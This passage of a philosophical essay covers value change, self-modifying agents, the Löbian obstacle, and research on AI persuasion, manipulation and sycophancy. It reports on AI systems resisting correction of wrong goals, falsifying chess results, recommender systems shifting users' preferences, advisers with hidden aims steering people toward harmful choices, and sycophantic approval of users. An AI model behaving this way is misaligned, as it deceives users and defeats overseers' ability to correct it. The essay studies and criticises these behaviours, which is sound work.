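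Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* changes the offer so that the pill makes Gandhi only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, and he can give the million dollars to charity. Gandhi accepts, because with 99 per cent of his old reluctance he is still very unlikely to hurt anybody. He then gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might think it right to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has already taken five, so he cares a little less about pacifism and finds the original Gandhi rather a prig. If each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

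Some invented numbers show why each step looks reasonable. Suppose Gandhi counts every million dollars as 10 points of good, and counts the harm of moving k per cent from his current values as k² points. One pill is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points to him. Five pills are worth 50 − 25 = 25, and six only 24, so he plans to stop at five. But after five pills he measures the harm from his new values, and another five again look like a gain of 25. By the original Gandhi's count, a hundred pills are worth 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000 points. If he can't control his later selves, his choice is between no pills and all hundred, so he should refuse the first one even though it would be worth taking by itself.

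Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind himself in advance, for example by swearing to stop at five pills, or by giving his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate by settling on conspicuous points. Even if the fence failed and Gandhi stopped at eight pills, he would still be 16 points better off by his original count than if he had refused them all.

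The pill has parallels in ordinary life. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem well worth a little lost sleep, and at 12:10 another ten do too. There is also some experimental evidence that people overlook gradual change. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported in 2009 that participants who had to approve other people's estimates of the money in a jar accepted inflated estimates more often when the exaggeration had grown gradually than when it appeared suddenly. Those participants failed to object to someone else's dishonesty, which is not quite the same as losing a value of their own.

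A first step doesn't always lead to a second. As Alexander notes, several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for many years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) distinguishes several ways one decision can make another more likely, some of which involve no change of values. For example, once a city has paid for street cameras, adding facial recognition software costs less. Gandhi's case is closer to what Volokh calls an attitude-altering slope, where people come to think a policy is acceptable because they already live with something like it. Such slopes are more worrying for moral reflection because the people on them lose their reason to stop.

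### Who chooses the improvement?

Small steps can also improve a person's values. A slightly kinder Gandhi might choose a pill that made him kinder still. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that people should look for drugs or other biological means of making themselves more moral, because human sympathies evolved in small groups and are too narrow for a world with nuclear weapons and climate change.

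Persson and Savulescu recognize that such a programme faces a bootstrapping problem, because the people who most need to improve would have to choose the improvement themselves. A cruel man may think compassion a weakness and want a pill for courage instead. If his government chooses for him, the officials may share his faults and may also be tempted to confuse goodness with obedience.

Even well-meaning people would have trouble telling which drugs were improvements. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, made volunteers more likely to judge it wrong to kill one person at close quarters in order to save several. A philosopher who thinks such killing is wrong would call this progress, while a utilitarian would call it a side effect. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin, a hormone reputed to make people trusting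 and kind, led Dutch volunteers to favour their own group. Other researchers have since questioned many findings about oxytocin. But if this one is right, someone who already cared mostly about his own group could take the hormone, feel more loving, and conclude that it had made him a better person.

The problem is less severe for people who are only partly bad. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't want this, so she already has a motive to choose a drug that would make her less spiteful. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who deliberately acquire a value they only half understand, like a student who takes a music course because she suspects she is missing something. Such people use the better part of their judgement to improve the rest. The cruel man may lack this better judgement or ignore it.

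### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Computer scientists have studied self-modification in simple mathematical models, where they can prove which agents would choose to change their own goals. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true. At each step in their models, an agent acts and can also replace either its way of choosing actions or its utility function, a formula that gives whatever has happened so far a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less than earlier ones.

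One example is a program that earns points by playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose that the program now earns an average of 0.6 points a move and would earn only 0.1 if it stopped trying to win, and that each move counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A steady score of s per move is then worth 10s in total. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

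- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at the time. It expects a total of 10 if it rewrites its goal and 6 if it doesn't, so it rewrites.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but doesn't take into account that a rewrite would change how it plays. It expects 6 either way and is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees how it would play after the rewrite. It expects 1 if it rewrites and 6 if it doesn't, so it leaves its goal alone.

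Everitt and colleagues proved the general version of each result. A realistic agent may still modify itself, perhaps to run faster, but every change it makes will serve its original goal at least as well as making no change would. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent is safe even when it breaks ties at random.

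The original Gandhi acts like a realistic agent when he refuses the murder pill. In Alexander's version he behaves more like an ignorant agent, because he plans to stop at five pills without considering what he will do once he has taken them. Someone who enters a bliss machine because everyone who comes out calls it the highest good reasons like a hedonistic agent.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly which of its actions would modify it and what those actions would do. The results also don't cover an agent that keeps its goal but tampers with the evidence, for example by altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

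### Why a reasoner can't prove that its successor is sound

A realistic agent needs to foresee what its successor will do, which is difficult if the successor is smarter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) points out that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. An obvious one would be that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever it can prove is true.

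Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found in 2013 that an agent using formal logic can't establish this about a successor that reasons as it does. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a paper announced as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a reasoner has proved that if it can prove a new program safe, the program is safe. The reasoner can then prove that the program is safe without looking at it. Logicians can construct a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, the program is safe". The argument then runs as follows.

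1. If the reasoner could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable. Putting the two together, it could prove that the program is safe.
2. The reasoner can follow step 1 itself. So it can prove that if L is provable, the safety of the program is provable too.
3. It has already proved that if the safety of the program is provable, the program is safe. So it can prove that if L is provable, the program is safe.
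4. But that is L. The reasoner has now proved L, and by step 1 it can prove that the program is safe.

The same argument works for any claim in place of "the program is safe", including "0 = 1". A reasoner that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could therefore prove anything. So a consistent reasoner can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, or that all the proofs of a successor with the same rules are.

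*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that abandons its default action only when it has a proof that another action is at least as good. Such an agent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite of itself if the new version would use the same logic. Simply having the agent assume that whatever this logic proves is true makes matters worse. Suppose the agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so it is fine to wait. Its successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

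They discuss two partial solutions. An agent could start with a strong logic and give each successor a slightly weaker one that the stronger can prove sound, but the extra strength might run out after, for example, seven rewrites. Agents could also use an endless series of logics in which each can prove that the next is right about a limited class of claims, such as that the AI will not destroy the world before a given date. This allows any number of rewrites, but only for goals that agents can express in such claims.

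Researchers have since looked for other ways around the obstacle. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proposes a weaker sense in which a formal system can affirm its own soundness, and suggests that agents could use it when deciding what to approve. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief. If the people these logics describe can think about self-referential sentences, one of the logics implies that they know everything, including contradictions. Ahrenbach offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

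Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to reasoning with probabilities, so an agent that is only fairly sure of its successor may avoid the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (*Understanding Trust*, 2025) prove that certain agents of this kind never strictly prefer to modify themselves. But they assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results sketches and admit that the assumptions are unrealistic.

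### What the proofs leave open about people

Neither set of results settles much about human beings, who, unlike the paperclip robot in *On the limits of idealized values*, have no single written goal. A woman deciding whether to have a child may care about her career, her sleep and her future family in ways that conflict, so she can't decide just by judging the future by her present goals. She may also now want to become wiser, which she could do only by letting some of her other desires change.

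The Löbian obstacle is even further from ordinary life. People trust their future selves on the basis of experience, as they do doctors and bus drivers, and accept some risk of being wrong. They don't demand a proof, so the obstacle is no new reason for them to distrust their judgement. In practice, it matters mostly to engineers who hope to prove once and for all that a self-improving AI will stay safe.

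### Protecting values also protects errors

The realistic agent protects whatever goal it starts with, which is a problem even though it seems like the right agent to build. Everitt and colleagues point out that if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant its goal to improve as it learned, it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learned, because it would judge later goals by its present one and see them as mistakes.

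Human institutions have had the same trouble. The framers made the US Constitution hard to amend so that temporary majorities couldn't undo it. They also forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. That clause preserved the agreement between the states, but it also protected the slave trade for twenty years.

People can protect their values more selectively by blocking certain causes of change and staying open to others. Gandhi can swear off pills and still listen to arguments against pacifism, and the lawyer can insist on a smaller caseload without promising never to change her mind about her clients. This seems much better than trying to freeze a set of values, but people may choose badly which causes to block. The man with the creed, for example, believes he is guarding against corruption whenever he refuses to listen to a critic.

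In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears he will lose his ideals. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Wealth and comfort may have corrupted him, or he may have spent twenty years learning how estates are run and found a better way to help the peasants. Her promise requires her to refuse in either case.

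## What separates manipulation from honest persuasion about values?

Knowing that someone had set out to change the nobleman's mind would not help his wife judge his change of heart, because manipulators and honest persuaders both try to change minds. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that turns altruists into egoists without saying anything false. If the nobleman had read it, he would now want to keep his land, and he would be glad he had read the book.

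The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common way to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Manipulators influence people without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuaders use honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. The novel is a hard case because the nobleman knows what he is reading, finds nothing false in it and endorses his new values, yet his wife could reasonably feel that he had been manipulated.

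### Whether the message matters

Carlsmith imagines an orator, or a pattern of pixels, that could convince people of anything, and suggests that this counts against such methods of persuasion. A listener who knows that the orator convinces nine people in ten of whatever his client wants has no reason to treat her own conviction as evidence that he is right. Carlsmith notes that idealizing subjectivists can't make this objection about questions of pure value.

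But some harmless influences also work whatever their content. Most people are attached to the town they grew up in and would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there, and few consider this manipulation. The test also misses manipulative messages that work because of what they say. A rumour that a neighbouring people murders children can start a massacre, while a rumour about their cooking probably can't. The egoist novel may pass the test too, since its author might not have been able to write an equally effective novel in favour of eating bricks.

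### Whether it bypasses reasoning

Another common view is that manipulators bypass a person's reasoning, while honest persuaders appeal to it. This explains what is wrong with hypnosis, and with a cult recruiter who rewards a newcomer with affection each time she gives up a doubt.

Yet some good influences don't work through argument. In an example of Carlsmith's, Denny is about to buy a grand piano instead of giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, although he knows the money would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate the money. A photograph of a sick child might have the same effect without any argument, and he could be right to think it had helped him take in something he already knew.

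People also adopt opinions from trusted friends without hearing the reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggest that deferring to an AI system this way can hold back a person's moral growth, whereas being convinced by its reasons can support that growth. That is a good argument for asking for reasons, but a friend who gives an honest opinion without any hasn't manipulated anyone.

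Someone can also manipulate people through their reasoning. A lobbyist who wants to keep a pesticide on the market might give a minister twelve sound studies that found no harm and leave out thirty that found some. The more carefully the minister reasons from the twelve, the more likely he is to reach the lobbyist's conclusion. A defender of the test could say that the lobbyist has deceived the minister about the evidence as a whole. This seems right, but then the lobbyist's act is manipulation because it deceives, and the novel doesn't deceive anyone.

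### Whether the person would accept the change

A test that leaves more to the person concerned is whether they would accept the change if they learned how it came about. The philosopher John Christman proposed a version in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have if they had paid attention. They must also be minimally rational, and their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that impairs self-reflection. The test works well for Betty, who took up a cause to impress a friend and drops it once she realizes this.

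Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a harder case. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase her competing values and give her Ann's. When Beth reflects on her life, she wholeheartedly approves of it. Mele thinks Beth doesn't govern herself as Ann does, even though their values now match, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

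If Beth found out what the dean did, she might well be grateful to him, because she now values philosophy above almost everything else. Christman could answer that the old Beth would have resisted if she had noticed what was happening. This gives the right verdict on Beth but is too strict in other cases. The man whose parents taught him to despise Catholics would also have resisted if he had noticed his prejudice fading over the barbecues. Neither self's approval is a reliable test, since the earlier self would reject some improvements and the later self would approve of thorough brainwashing.

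A clumsy brainwasher would leave Beth some old values that gave her a reason to object when she learned she had been brainwashed, but a skilled one wouldn't. Asking the later self whether she objects is therefore better at detecting clumsy manipulation than skilled manipulation. Christman's requirement that nothing has impaired her reflection doesn't clearly help, because Beth reasons as well as she ever did. He could say that the new values themselves impair her reflection, but he would already need some way to tell which values came from manipulation.

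Researchers face the same difficulty when they decide which chatbot conversations went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for harmful patterns in real conversations with AI systems, counts a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user thinks about the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. A user could easily meet this standard even if a chatbot had changed their values as thoroughly as the brainwashers changed Beth's.

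*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, has a stricter rule. An assistant loses points if it subtly steers users away from a value they have stated, for example by introducing counterarguments they didn't ask for. The rule could protect people from a chatbot that nudged millions of users towards its maker's opinions. But it would also penalize a chatbot for telling a father who is about to disown his daughter over her marriage that he might be wrong to put family honour first.

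### Acceptance produced by power

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams proposed a "critical theory test" for cases where people believe a story that justifies someone else's power over them. Their belief doesn't support the power if the power itself produced the belief. Suppose a king's priests convince the peasants that God chose him, and jail anyone who teaches otherwise. The king can't cite the peasants' belief as evidence of his right to rule. By the same reasoning, the dean can't defend himself by pointing out that Beth is grateful.

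The test is hard to apply to education. Democratic states run schools that teach children to value democracy, and many adults who value it learned to at school. If this were enough to discount their support, hardly any government that educated its citizens could be legitimate. A natural reply is that pupils in a democracy can also hear objections to it, and that its opponents can publish without going to jail. The reply is good, but it relies on a judgement about how the state persuades people, so we can't decide whether to discount their support just by knowing that the state caused it.

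The test also can't settle cases where nobody's power is at stake. Whoever wrote the egoist novel, for example, may have died a century ago and gained nothing from converting the nobleman.

### Ideas that spread by themselves

Some ideas might be so contagious that most people who seriously consider them adopt them, even if nobody set out to convert anyone. Carlsmith imagines one such idea taking over every version of him.

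How fast an idea spreads depends on how many people its believers tell and how many of those people adopt it. Suppose each new believer explains an idea to two people and 60 per cent of them adopt it. Each round of converts is then 1.2 times as large as the last, so a first round of 1,000 grows to about 38,000 after twenty more rounds. If only 40 per cent adopt the idea, each round is 0.8 times as large as the last, and the 1,000 shrinks to about 12. An idea could spread faster just because it is more exciting, or because it includes an instruction to recruit others.

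A contagious idea may still be true. Nearly everyone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes comes to believe the conclusion. But people can check each step of that proof. There may be no similar way to check a new vision of life, and anyone who investigates one closely risks being converted.

In their Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss obstacles that could prevent a very good future even if most people wanted one, such as an early event that leaves later generations unable to achieve it. That could happen if nearly everyone adopted an idea that led them to ignore its critics.

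### AI systems that can change what people want

An AI system could also change people's values without intending to manipulate them, because doing so raises its score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a formula that scores what the system does by how much the person wants it. In the model, this function can change over time, including in response to the system's actions.

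In their simplest example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want to see them all the time. At each step, the system can either show him this material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores the material at −100 each time, and conspiracy-theorist Bob scores it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0.

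If each step's score depends on what Bob wants at the time, the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him the material and gains 100 each time after that. It breaks even after two steps and is 800 points ahead after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although ordinary Bob would score those ten steps at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

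They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person's preferences can change only once and can't change back. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any they could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because a small gain at every later step eventually outweighs any initial loss. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which attracts users now but makes them distrust its recommendations later.

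We can't always tell from the scores alone whether the system has manipulated someone, because good influence can produce the same scores. Suppose the system gets a boy to practise the piano, which he hates the first time and loves ever after. The system scores −100 once and +100 from then on, as it did with Bob, but most parents would be pleased. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story can make the influence in their own example look desirable.

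Engineers could count preferences other than the ones a person has at each moment, but the seven alternatives that Carroll and colleagues consider also have drawbacks.

- The person's final preferences. The system can then create the preferences that will judge it. A single step is enough to turn Bob into someone who scores that step at +100.
- The person's initial preferences. These protect ordinary Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one. They can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. The system encourages him, he comes to hate the life, and it keeps encouraging him.
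- The preferences the person would have developed without the system. Bob could then lose interest in conspiracy theories naturally, but the system couldn't help him develop any better than he would have on his own. It would also still push Derek into poetry.
- The person's preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how they would naturally develop. This prevents influence, but may leave the system unable to do much at all. A good tutor, for example, changes what pupils are interested in.
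- The person's preferences about the next step only. This makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait.
- One privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have after ideal reflection. Somebody has to choose the set, which revives all the disputes about how to idealize people. Acting on it may also lead the person away from it, as with Derek.
- Every set of preferences the person might come to have. The system may act only if none of them would rank the result below what would happen if it did nothing. This is the safest rule, but in Bob's case it permits only doing nothing.

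Carroll and colleagues suspect that no choice is best in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people without any theory of whose wishes count still manage to help friends whose wishes change. This seems fair, though a friend usually has less to gain from changing those wishes than a company that earns money from clicks does.

### Experiments on deliberate influence

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an AI adviser secretly works against the person it advises. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend. In each, they rated four options, discussed them with an adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful, such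 as a tracker that didn't exist or a habit of blaming oneself.

One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had a hidden aim. It earned 100 points for steering a participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

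In the emotional situations, participants shifted to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either kind of hidden-aim adviser, compared with 13 per cent with the neutral one. In the financial situations, the figures were about 60 and 28 per cent, though the abstract of this early version gives 36 per cent for the neutral adviser. The list of tactics made little difference. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the shifts in the published version were up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones.

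Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the financial situations, 87 per cent said this of the adviser with only a hidden aim, 79 per cent of the one that also had tactics, and 98 per cent of the neutral adviser. In the emotional situations, the figures were 86, 76 and 87 per cent. But in the financial situations, 13 per cent of participants whose adviser had only a hidden aim, and 29 per cent of those whose adviser also had tactics, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted.

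Participants gave these answers before the researchers explained the experiment. Many would presumably have changed their minds if they had learned that their adviser earned points for recommending a tracker that didn't exist. Asking whether people would accept a change once they knew its cause works well in such cases, because the advisers mostly changed participants' beliefs about the options, not what they wanted from a tracker. It would work less well if an adviser had changed what they wanted.

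*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on what makes AI systems persuasive about politics. In these, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive of the eight strategies tested was offering plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than that instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. In a follow-up with one model, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

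The more persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. When told to use information, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, but only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly double the average. But the falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. Telling one model to invent facts made it no more persuasive, so the errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

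Speed seems to give AI systems an advantage over human persuaders. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the AI.

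These results make it harder to say whether a persuader has bypassed someone's reasoning. The AI systems offered reasons, as an honest persuader would. But the conversations in the 2025 study lasted nine minutes on average, which is too little time to check 25 claims, so participants probably took many of them on trust.

Choosing a tracker is quite unlike moral reflection, because buyers already know roughly what they want. Forming a political opinion is closer, but it depends partly on beliefs about what a policy will do, and facts can change those beliefs without changing anyone's values. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Giving to charity is a moral choice, but a donor may have cared about children all along and needed only some encouragement to give.

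*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after conversations with another chatbot about non-moral matters, and participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

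This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme anyway when people rate the same case again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but their comparison ratings started near the middle, where this tendency would hardly show. The study also didn't compare the chatbot with a friend who sincerely disagreed and might have moved people just as far. Someone who judges a case of nepotism half a point less harshly may also have the same values as before.

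Other research suggests that telling people how they were influenced may not be enough. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people, some of whom wrote about issues such as the death penalty with an AI tool that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the tool's bias, even when they were warned beforehand or told about the bias afterwards. They may have reconsidered and decided that their new opinions were better, or the writing may have changed which arguments seemed convincing to them, and in either case they would say that they accepted the change.

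## What does advice from AI do to people's judgement?

An AI system can influence moral thinking even if nobody has given it a hidden aim or built it to persuade. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who came to work drunk, and gets a poor answer. If she follows it, she has reached one wrong conclusion, which she may later correct. But if, after a year of asking about such things, she no longer stops to wonder whether she knows enough to decide, the advice has changed how she reflects. She might have lost only the habit of weighing a case by herself, or she might have lost the ability too. Most experiments on AI advice measure changes in people's conclusions, and only a few have much to do with habits or abilities.

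### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The clearest evidence about how AI advice affects a habit of judgement comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions they expected it to get wrong.

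In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6 per cent. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people had asked for it, the figures were 35 and 1 per cent. People with AI were also much less accurate. When no money was at stake, they got 9 per cent of the questions right, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. Yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

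Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the second of these experiments, people could choose whether to ask for advice, and a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. The results are below, with the wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

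| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 36 cents. The payments helped people with AI a little. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to admit ignorance. This seems right about the experiments, but a few minutes with a chatbot could hardly have removed that capacity, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of using one for years.

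They also argue that participants' reliance on the AI wasn't sensible, because the AI was bad. But participants had little way of knowing this. Better models often got most of these questions right, so anyone used to them would have had some reason to trust the advice. In the experiment that measured confidence alongside payments, people with AI were 74 per cent confident on average, and someone that confident should answer under those payment rules. Their mistake may have been trusting the adviser too much rather than being careless about what they knew. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with advice that is usually right.

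Being able to suspend judgement matters a great deal to moral reflection. Anna, who heard three arguments about killing, went wrong because she treated a principle as settled before she had heard the argument she would have found most convincing. Someone who admits that she doesn't know has a reason to keep looking and to ask other people. The nurse must still either report her colleague or not, but she can do either while regarding the question as open. If a fluent answer from an AI makes someone feel that she knows, she loses one of her main reasons to think again.

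The film questions weren't moral ones, and people may treat the two differently. Most people have a gut feeling about a drunk nurse, which hardly anyone has about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and that feeling might make them slower to accept a chatbot's answer. On the other hand, they could look up the turtle's colour and discover their mistake, which they can't do with a moral question. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect on any subject where AI readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only films.

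### Moral verdicts from a chatbot

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. They then showed each participant one of these answers, chosen at random, before asking about one of two trolley cases, either diverting the trolley or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

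People's judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read. In the bridge case, the advice reversed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers said the advice came from a chatbot or from a moral adviser.

Participants mostly didn't notice this influence. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80 per cent said yes. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if people could set it aside, the judgements they said they would have made should have been about the same in both groups. These judgements still differed according to the advice, and among people who knew that it came from ChatGPT, they differed about as much as the actual ones. Only 67 per cent of participants thought that the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical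 than the others.

The results come from only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because Krügel and colleagues left out anyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, and it makes sense to study people who had understood the advice. But the people who remembered the advice may have been those it influenced most, so the effect across all participants could be smaller.

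*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up with 1,925 participants in two studies, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions barely changed, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were easier for both experts and AI to influence, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

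These experiments show that advice can change people's conclusions about moral cases, at least for a few minutes, but not that it makes people worse at judging. The order of two trolley cases can also shift the judgements of philosophers who have no adviser, so people were already open to such influences. Still, people's failure to notice the influence makes mistakes harder to correct later. If the nurse believes that the chatbot's verdict was her own view all along, she won't think to reconsider it when she learns that the chatbot gives other people the opposite verdict.

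### Advisers that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than be accurate. Sycophantic advice mostly pushes a person further in the direction she already favours, whereas inconsistent advice might push her in either direction.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these people to be in the wrong, but the models approved of what they had done in 51 per cent of cases on average. The average was 47 per cent for a set of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

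The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test the effects of such approval. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the forum's conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those with a supportive chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with a critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read support.

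The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the effect. Someone who is angry with her brother may be able to see his side but not think of it unless something reminds her.

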